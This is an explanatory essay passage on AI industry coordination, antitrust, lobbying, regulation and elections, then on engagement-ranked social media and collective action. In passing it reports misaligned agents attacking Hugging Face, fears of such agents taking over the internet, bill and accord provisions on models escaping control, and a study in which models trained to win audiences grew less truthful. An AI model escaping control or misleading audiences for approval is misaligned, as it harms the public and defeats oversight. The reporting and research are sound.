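Embedded evaluators may provide better evidence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff have employee-like access, and the company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger Zvi praised both companies but thought neither had granted the full access Amodei described, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. When METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

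OpenAI made a further commitment on 30 November, when Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked every leading developer to promise the same. Tech Trenches points out that they gave no measurable threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, so outsiders cannot yet tell what would count as breaking the promise.

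### An antitrust suit

American law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slowdown. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements between competitors that restrain trade. They want three times their damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

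Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, writes that the consumers who brought the suit rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day another OpenAI executive said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

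If this suit succeeds, companies' public assurances to each other that they will slow down could be used as evidence of an illegal agreement, so they would have a reason to say less.

Antitrust officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety.

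Mondaq's distinction between sharing information and coordinating development explains part of this disagreement. Officials have accepted since 2014 that companies may share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning could cover warnings about dangerous models. An agreement on release dates or the speed of development is closer to an agreement to limit output. Each company can still slow its own work, as Anthropic says it has done. New government guidance could reassure companies but would not stop private lawsuits.

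### The White House accord

In late September, President Trump met AI executives and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The government planned no regulation for the time being.

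In October a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. It commissioned a study of AI risks and assigned an official to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord (CNA, 2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
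|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the endorsements in September. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge what the audit achieved. Researchers told NPR that tests often fail to predict how AI systems will behave in use, and the companies being assessed have more power than their evaluators. None of the milestones limits how fast a company may develop its models.

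### Competition with China

Amodei argued that any slowdown by democratic countries should give up no more than their lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. President Trump, whose administration wants to stay ahead of China, rejected a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

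Berkowitz found no sign in September that anyone in China was reconsidering the pace of development in the same way. The Future of Life Institute had reported in July that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no full safety framework. Its reviewers criticised Chinese companies for leaving safety to their government, which they called "complete passivity", but found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers.

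These observations don't show that Chinese developers would refuse to slow down. They were behind, so an American proposal to slow everyone would have preserved their rivals' lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leading country can be cautious, while one far behind takes risks to catch up. Amodei also noted that the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could provide some of the information a later agreement would need, but neither country has to slow down to use it.

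### What changed between February and November?

The commercial rewards for advancing quickly remained large. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November in an $81 billion offering, and warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But the commercial risk of being cautious may have fallen. Dearnaley suggests that American companies worried less about Chinese rivals after making it harder for those rivals to train on the output of American models. Anthropic's shares also rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, although index funds had to buy the shares that day.

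Beliefs about the danger changed more visibly. Amodei gave two reasons for his new position. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He also thought extra time had become more useful, because models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI, whereas current ones offered "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

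An estimate by METR supports part of this account. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, and that the company's own use of AI probably caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR published the estimate after Amodei's September essay, so it can't have been his reason for writing, but it makes his stated reason more credible.

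Political pressure grew over the same months. In February Anthropic had complained that safety had little support in Washington. By mid-September, less than two months before the midterm elections, members of Congress were asking the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. By October campaign groups that favoured AI safety had become a major source of election money, while Leading the Future, a group that opposed strict regulation, reported no new donations for the previous quarter.

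These changes came so close together that their timing cannot show which mattered most. Political pressure explains the public endorsements and the accord well, since they required little of the companies and might have forestalled stricter rules. It explains Anthropic's pretraining delay less well, because the company first disclosed the delay among the risks in a prospectus, where few voters would look, and Amodei publicised it only after the election. Changed beliefs and the company's wish to protect its weights explain that decision better.

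Anthropic's delay also contradicts what industry leaders suggested in February, when Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without help from regulators. By November no law required Anthropic to wait, and it had not made the delay conditional on its rivals. So for at least six weeks, competition did not prevent a leading company from slowing down. Amodei now wants Congress to require any leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted on its own.

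## How far do AI companies shape the rules on purpose?

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law to slow Anthropic and its rivals, but by the November 2026 elections Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI. On the intent-based account, the companies are to blame. Their lobbying is certainly deliberate, but it is harder to establish whether they wanted weak rules and whether the rules would have been stronger without their influence.

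### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures total $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives about $7.5 million for the same three companies. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though it also lobbies on other matters, such as children's safety online.

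The growth in AI lobbying is recent. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. By spring 2026, those three, along with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, were paying 324 lobbyists. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. By comparison, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the Waxman–Markey climate bill.

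These reports reveal little about what the companies wanted. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists bills on chip exports, children's safety, military AI and jobs, but does not show whether the company supported or opposed them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks the industry has lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for its growth.

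### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued over a model that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

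Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers. It requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require outside audits or create special liability for a catastrophe. Newsom therefore accepted the narrow scope he had objected to in a law without the requirements that would have cost the companies more, which suggests that the industry's opposition mattered more than his stated reason. However, a group of experts he appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency, which could also explain his decision to sign SB 53.

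Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had asked only for transparency because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He now wanted binding rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory tests and government power to block unsafe models. A company trying to delay regulation might have given the same explanation for waiting, but it would have had less reason to call for binding rules afterwards.

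### Overriding state laws

Federal law can *pre-empt*, or override, state law. Most of the industry would rather follow one set of national rules than fifty sets of state rules. But if Congress overrides state laws without adopting strong rules of its own, the companies avoid both state regulation and strong federal regulation.

In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to put a ten-year ban in the annual defence bill also failed, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. In December President Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws they considered onerous.

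In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The two representatives later introduced the FRONTIER Act. After the November elections Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

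A 99–1 defeat is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies control Congress. But they may still be able to block bills they oppose, because a bill can be stopped at many stages.

### The midterm elections

Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wanted light federal rules in place of state ones. Its largest donors included investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Public First supported stricter oversight. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Public First raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

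The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

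Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future. The candidates Leading the Future backed didn't always support its positions, either. The group spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

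The industry's support for Leading the Future also weakened. Brockman had given $25 million, but he dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested against the campaign targeting Bores. The Intercept analyzed election records and found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

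A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might quietly weaken a bill to avoid becoming the next target, and election results wouldn't show it. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters much more than the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit.

### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft AI safety bill in Congress. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings and submit to regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent and foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce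 Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised those limits as too high. California's SB 53 uses the same two figures to define the catastrophic risks a company has to plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model.

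The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concluded that the company was sacrificing safety to protect its business.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying that no other leading laboratory had offered as much. But he said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still limit those powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, because the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in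 February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company could therefore propose such limits either to escape regulation or because it feared political punishment.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that any override of state law should be narrow and that the company would rewrite that part. He also said the draft bill left out Amodei's September proposals on pacing because some were too new to turn into legal language, as quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Amodei did propose a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve AI in the principles he published on 30 November, quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which makes Cimino's explanation more credible. Still, for a time Anthropic was asking Congress in private for less than its chief executive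 was asking for in public.

### Blocking rules or writing them

Some critics say AI companies block regulation to protect their growth, while others say they exaggerate the danger of AI to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. The latter would be a form of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage.

OpenAI has faced both accusations. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models, which critics saw as a way to keep competitors out. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before each release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been more willing to support regulation when it seemed unlikely. As in the earlier example of the solvent makers, a company held back only by competition should welcome a rule that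 binds all its rivals. OpenAI's preference for a national rule over a Californian one is consistent with this, but it later objected to a national approval requirement too.

The accusation of blocking fits Leading the Future better than the industry as a whole. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. But Public First, whose largest backer was Anthropic, outspent Leading the Future. Leading the Future denies that it opposes all rules. After the election, its spokesman said regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about passing it should build a broad coalition.

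David Sacks made the best-known case for the capture charge in a September 2026 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He said they also had selfish reasons to do so, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and their customers want predictable models. He also said METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as an independent evaluator.

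Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), expressed a similar suspicion in his "moat-digging" remark, that large companies want a barrier against competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission under President Biden, also saw no need for special treatment, according to Mondaq. She said existing laws already cover dangerous products. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

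Regulation can favour large companies. If safety tests cost $10 million a year, they take half the revenue of a company that earns $20 million and 0.2% of the revenue of one that earns $5 billion. But Anthropic's framework would exempt most small companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a developer of very large models falls under the framework only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A company that crossed the revenue threshold would pay at most 2% of its revenue for the same tests.

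A limit on the pace of development could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it took effect. The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Anthropic would benefit in this way. The benefit is real, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic invented the danger. Many AI researchers with no stake in the company also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

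Sacks's dare to slow down without waiting for the government is in effect a test of sincerity, and Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining counts in the company's favour. But Sacks had also described slowing down as good business. Someone who accepts both arguments can attribute any choice Anthropic makes to self-interest, so they can no longer judge the company's sincerity by its conduct.

### Talk of a race with China

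In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that believes its rival is racing will expect no restraint from it, and will hurry its own developers and treat safety rules as a handicap. The rival sees this and hurries too, so talk of a race can cause one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted governments and researchers to present AI as a shared project with shared benefits instead.

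The stag hunt between two countries shows how talk alone could have this effect. Each country should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to cooperate. If speeches about a race lower that estimate from 80% to 70%, racing becomes the better choice, even though the payoffs haven't changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because both countries would race anyway.

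The people who talk this way draw different conclusions from it:

- *Against state rules.* A Leading the Future advertisement for a Texas candidate did not mention AI but promised investment "so we can defeat China", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. A draft of President Trump's order against state laws spoke of a "race with our adversaries".
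- *For selling chips to China.* Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. After months of his lobbying, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200.
- *For withholding chips from China.* Anthropic has long supported export controls, and Amodei also uses the race to set a limit on pacing.

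Nvidia would profit from selling chips to China, and Anthropic would profit if its Chinese rivals had fewer of them. Each company's conclusion matches its interests. That is a reason to be cautious about both arguments, but it doesn't mean either company is insincere.

It is hard to tell how much talk of a race has changed policy. Despite it, the Senate did not override state laws in 2025. Huang's lobbying preceded the chip decision and may have caused it, but talk of a race could equally have supported a refusal. *Global Times*'s hostile response to Amodei's September essay fits Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument better, because Amodei had tied any slowdown to keeping ahead of China. If Chinese developers would race whatever Americans said, though, the talk does not cause the race it describes. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

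### Rival companies and private documents

The AI companies' public disputes are evidence against a single coordinated plan. Anthropic financed one side of the midterm campaign, and OpenAI's president helped finance the other. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree over chip exports. Companies can still weaken regulation deliberately without coordinating, if each one lobbies against whichever rule would cost it most.

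The evidence of deception is stronger for climate change than for AI. Exxon's scientists accepted that fossil fuels were warming the planet, while the company publicly emphasised doubt. AI executives have been much more open about the gravest danger. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 open letter on the risk of extinction from AI.

There is evidence that AI companies have been less open about narrower matters. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that OpenAI had sent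 subpoenas to more nonprofits than previously known. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was funding its critics. Some of the nonprofits called the subpoenas intimidation.

These cases show secrecy and pressure on critics, but none shows a company publicly denying a danger that its own researchers had established. The internal Exxon papers did not become widely known until 2015, when some were almost forty years old, so it is too early to conclude that AI companies have nothing similar. Investigators may find any such papers sooner this time. The FTC has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, and Lau and colleagues report that after taking control of Congress in January 2027, Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose such incidents.

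## Do attention-driven platforms weaken collective action?

A lobbyist wants a particular rule to fail. Critics of social media describe a less direct threat to collective action, in which nobody has to oppose climate policy or AI safety at all. Platforms earn money by holding people's attention, and the critics argue that this has left the public too divided and misinformed to act together. Their argument has four links:

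1. Advertising revenue rewards platforms for engagement, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time.
2. Ranking posts by engagement favours divisive or false ones.
3. Those posts change people's attitudes.
4. The changed attitudes prevent collective action.

The explanation works only if all four links hold. If each link independently has a 70% chance of being true, the whole chain has about a 24% chance.

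### Selling attention

In an *attention economy*, businesses compete for people's limited time and sell it to advertisers. Suppose a platform shows an ad after every ten posts and earns 1 cent per ad. If reordering the posts leads each user to read 20 more a day, the platform earns another 2 cents per user. With 100 million users, that is $2 million a day.

Platforms used to show people the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Most now use *engagement-based ranking*, which orders posts by the clicks, replies and viewing time they are likely to produce. Twitter (now X) introduced a ranked feed in 2016. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that ranking holds attention. When the researchers moved some users from the chronological feed to the ranked one, 82% of them kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of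 those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The first link is therefore sound, although hostile content can also cost a platform money, because advertisers care about what appears next to their ads. In November 2023, Apple, Disney and IBM suspended their advertising on X during a row over antisemitic posts.

### How ranking could favour extreme posts

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tests the second link with a small news site built for the study. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, each labelled, for example, left, centre or right. They clicked on one and could say they would "like" or share it. Their choices changed the order in which later participants saw the articles. The topics were climate change, immigration, vaccination and gender policies.

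In a first round, 432 people saw articles listed in random order. About half of those with extreme views said they would like or share the article they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. Suppose a platform ranks articles by points, giving 1 point for each click and 100 more for a like or share. A click from someone with extreme views is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 100, or 51 points on average, while a click from a moderate who likes or shares 35% of the time is worth 36. So articles that appeal to people with extreme views rise up the list, where moderates are more likely to click on them too.

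In the second round, 1,534 people used one of two rankings. One counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other gave the 100-point bonus and kept separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing users. Centrist articles averaged position 2.4 under the click-only ranking. Under the bonus ranking, they fell to 3.9 for left-wing users and 5.5 for right-wing users, and both groups clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side.

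This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it works on a real platform. The second ranking combined the bonus with separate lists, and simulations suggested that the separate lists did more to divide the audience. "Extreme" described the outlet's political position, so an extreme article was not necessarily false or hostile. On climate change, left-wing and right-wing users moved further apart in what they read, but the overall increase in reading of extreme articles was not statistically significant.

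Evidence from real platforms is mixed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) cites several studies in which sensational, moralising or hostile posts received more engagement than others. One was a field experiment, which is better evidence that toxicity itself attracts engagement. But *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) found that hostile political posts on X received no more engagement than moderate political posts, though both received more than non-political ones. If that is typical, engagement-based ranking spreads hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

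In 2026, Mike Schäfer and Julia Metag reviewed two decades of research on social media and climate change. The University of Zurich summarises their findings in *Social Media Have Only Partially Democratized Climate Communication*. Politicians, government bodies and news organisations still dominate the discussion, but among the newer voices, climate sceptics have gained the most visibility. *Relative engagement with sources of climate misinformation is growing* (Storani, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 million posts and found that unreliable sources were attracting a growing share of engagement. This share could have grown because unreliable sources became more popular or because reliable ones lost readers.

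There is some reason to suspect that attention-driven platforms weaken collective action on climate change. Schäfer and Metag note that platforms often give less prominence to posts that link to other websites, as news organisations' posts usually do. Advertising money has also moved from news organisations to Meta and Google, leaving less for climate reporting.

Platforms may also weaken climate action by distracting people. Climate posts are a small fraction of what people see, far behind entertainment and lifestyle. People with little interest in climate change used to come across it in newspapers or on the evening news, and now do so less often. They may stop asking politicians about it even if they believe nothing false.

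The same ranking can help campaigners. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How AI influences climate emotions and actions* points out that emotional posts helped spread Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that rallied millions of people. Ranking that favours emotional posts can promote anger about inaction or hope, as well as hostility towards climate policy.

### Language models competing for an audience

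Ranking also affects what people write, because anyone who wants an audience has a reason to learn what succeeds. Language models increasingly do this writing. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training them to win an audience would make them less truthful. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay on destructive competition.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the social media task, a model wrote two posts about a news article, and 20 simulated users, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular post and on the users' comments. They ran similar contests for election messages and sales pitches. They instructed the models to be truthful.

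| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Disinformation before training | Disinformation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

El and Zou report the first result as a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is about three more false posts in every hundred. Some of the errors were small. In one example, the article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80.

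El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content, including populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims, in each of the two models, and nine of the ten measurements rose. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require falsehood.

Nobody in the experiment wanted the models to mislead. Training kept whatever the audience preferred, much as competition in Alchian's examples keeps whatever is profitable. The effects were small, though, and the models were far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people respond to false political posts.

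### Changing what people see

The third link is that divisive posts change attitudes. Researchers can test this by changing people's feeds and then asking them to rate their feelings about each political party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Affective polarization* is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other.

| Experiment | Participants and length | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
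|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Tens of thousands, three months | Chronological instead of ranked | None detected |
| X, 2023 | 4,965, seven weeks | Ranked or chronological | None detected |
| X, 2024 | 1,256, ten days | Fewer or more hostile posts | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386, six months | Five alternative rankings | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

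Academics ran the 2020 experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the US presidential election. Besides the chronological feed, they tried hiding reshared posts, showing people less content from politically like-minded sources, and removing political advertisements. The changes had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

These results are a serious problem for the third link, but they don't refute it. A chronological feed is not necessarily less harmful than a ranked one. On Facebook, it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political ones and more from untrustworthy sources. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed may have been less harmful than usual.

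Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason why turning off a ranked feed might have no effect. About three-quarters of the people in their 2023 experiment already used X's ranked feed, and moving them to the chronological one did not change their political views. But people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave higher priority to issues Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

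The probable explanation is that a ranked feed changes which accounts people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7% of users who had switched to it followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. People keep following such accounts after they turn the ranking off, so part of its influence remains. The Meta experiments could have missed such an effect because their participants had already used ranked feeds for years.

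X's ranking favoured conservative posts and gave less prominence to traditional news organisations. The experiment can't show whether the pursuit of engagement or Elon Musk's preferences caused this. Earlier research found that Twitter's original ranked feed also favoured right-wing posts, years before Musk bought the company, so his politics don't fully explain the result.

The ranking shifted opinions about current events, but neither change of feed affected party loyalty or affective polarization (dislike of the other party).

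Piccardi and colleagues tested the effects of hostile posts more directly in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. They classed posts with at least four of these features as polarizing. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

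One group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group and felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards. Another group saw 23% more and felt 2.5 degrees colder. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while using X, and the second reported more, but these emotional differences had disappeared by the final survey. Both changes in warmth had wide margins of error, and the true effect of removing the posts could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

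A week is too short to show whether the effect lasts. Stray and colleagues ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, to test five alternative feed rankings. One favoured compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and a second did this and also moved insults and outrage lower. A third added articles from reliable news organisations. The other two replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or that both sides would probably find interesting.

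On average, the alternative rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person at the 50th percentile would move to about the 49th. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

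Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree reduction with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. By that measure, the new rankings reversed two and a half years of growth, which is only about 6% of the 24-degree total increase.

Changing a whole platform could have a larger effect. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also changed only its users' feeds, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. Nobody has measured how much difference changing everyone's feed would make.

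### Does profit require division?

Critics often assume that a platform would have to give up profit to become less divisive. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested this by recording how long people used each platform. If a platform already ranks posts in the way that holds attention best, any other ranking should reduce the time people spend there.

| Platform | Change in active use per person per day |
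|---|---|
| Facebook | 22 seconds less |
| Reddit | 12 seconds less |
| X | 19 seconds more |

Facebook and Reddit fit the assumption, but X does not. On X, the alternative rankings held more attention while polarization fell, so the existing ranking was probably not the best available for either society or the business. Economists would say X was not on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options where nothing can be improved without making something else worse.

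This is good evidence against the claim that profit always requires division, but it doesn't prove that X could make more money by becoming less divisive. Each participant's feeds changed on all three platforms at once, so some of the extra time on X may have shifted from Facebook and Reddit, and it's unclear how much of the fall in polarization came from the changes on X. Time is also only a rough guide to revenue. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on average, especially with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, and unhappy users might eventually leave. The ranking that favoured posts that appealed to both parties reduced time on X.

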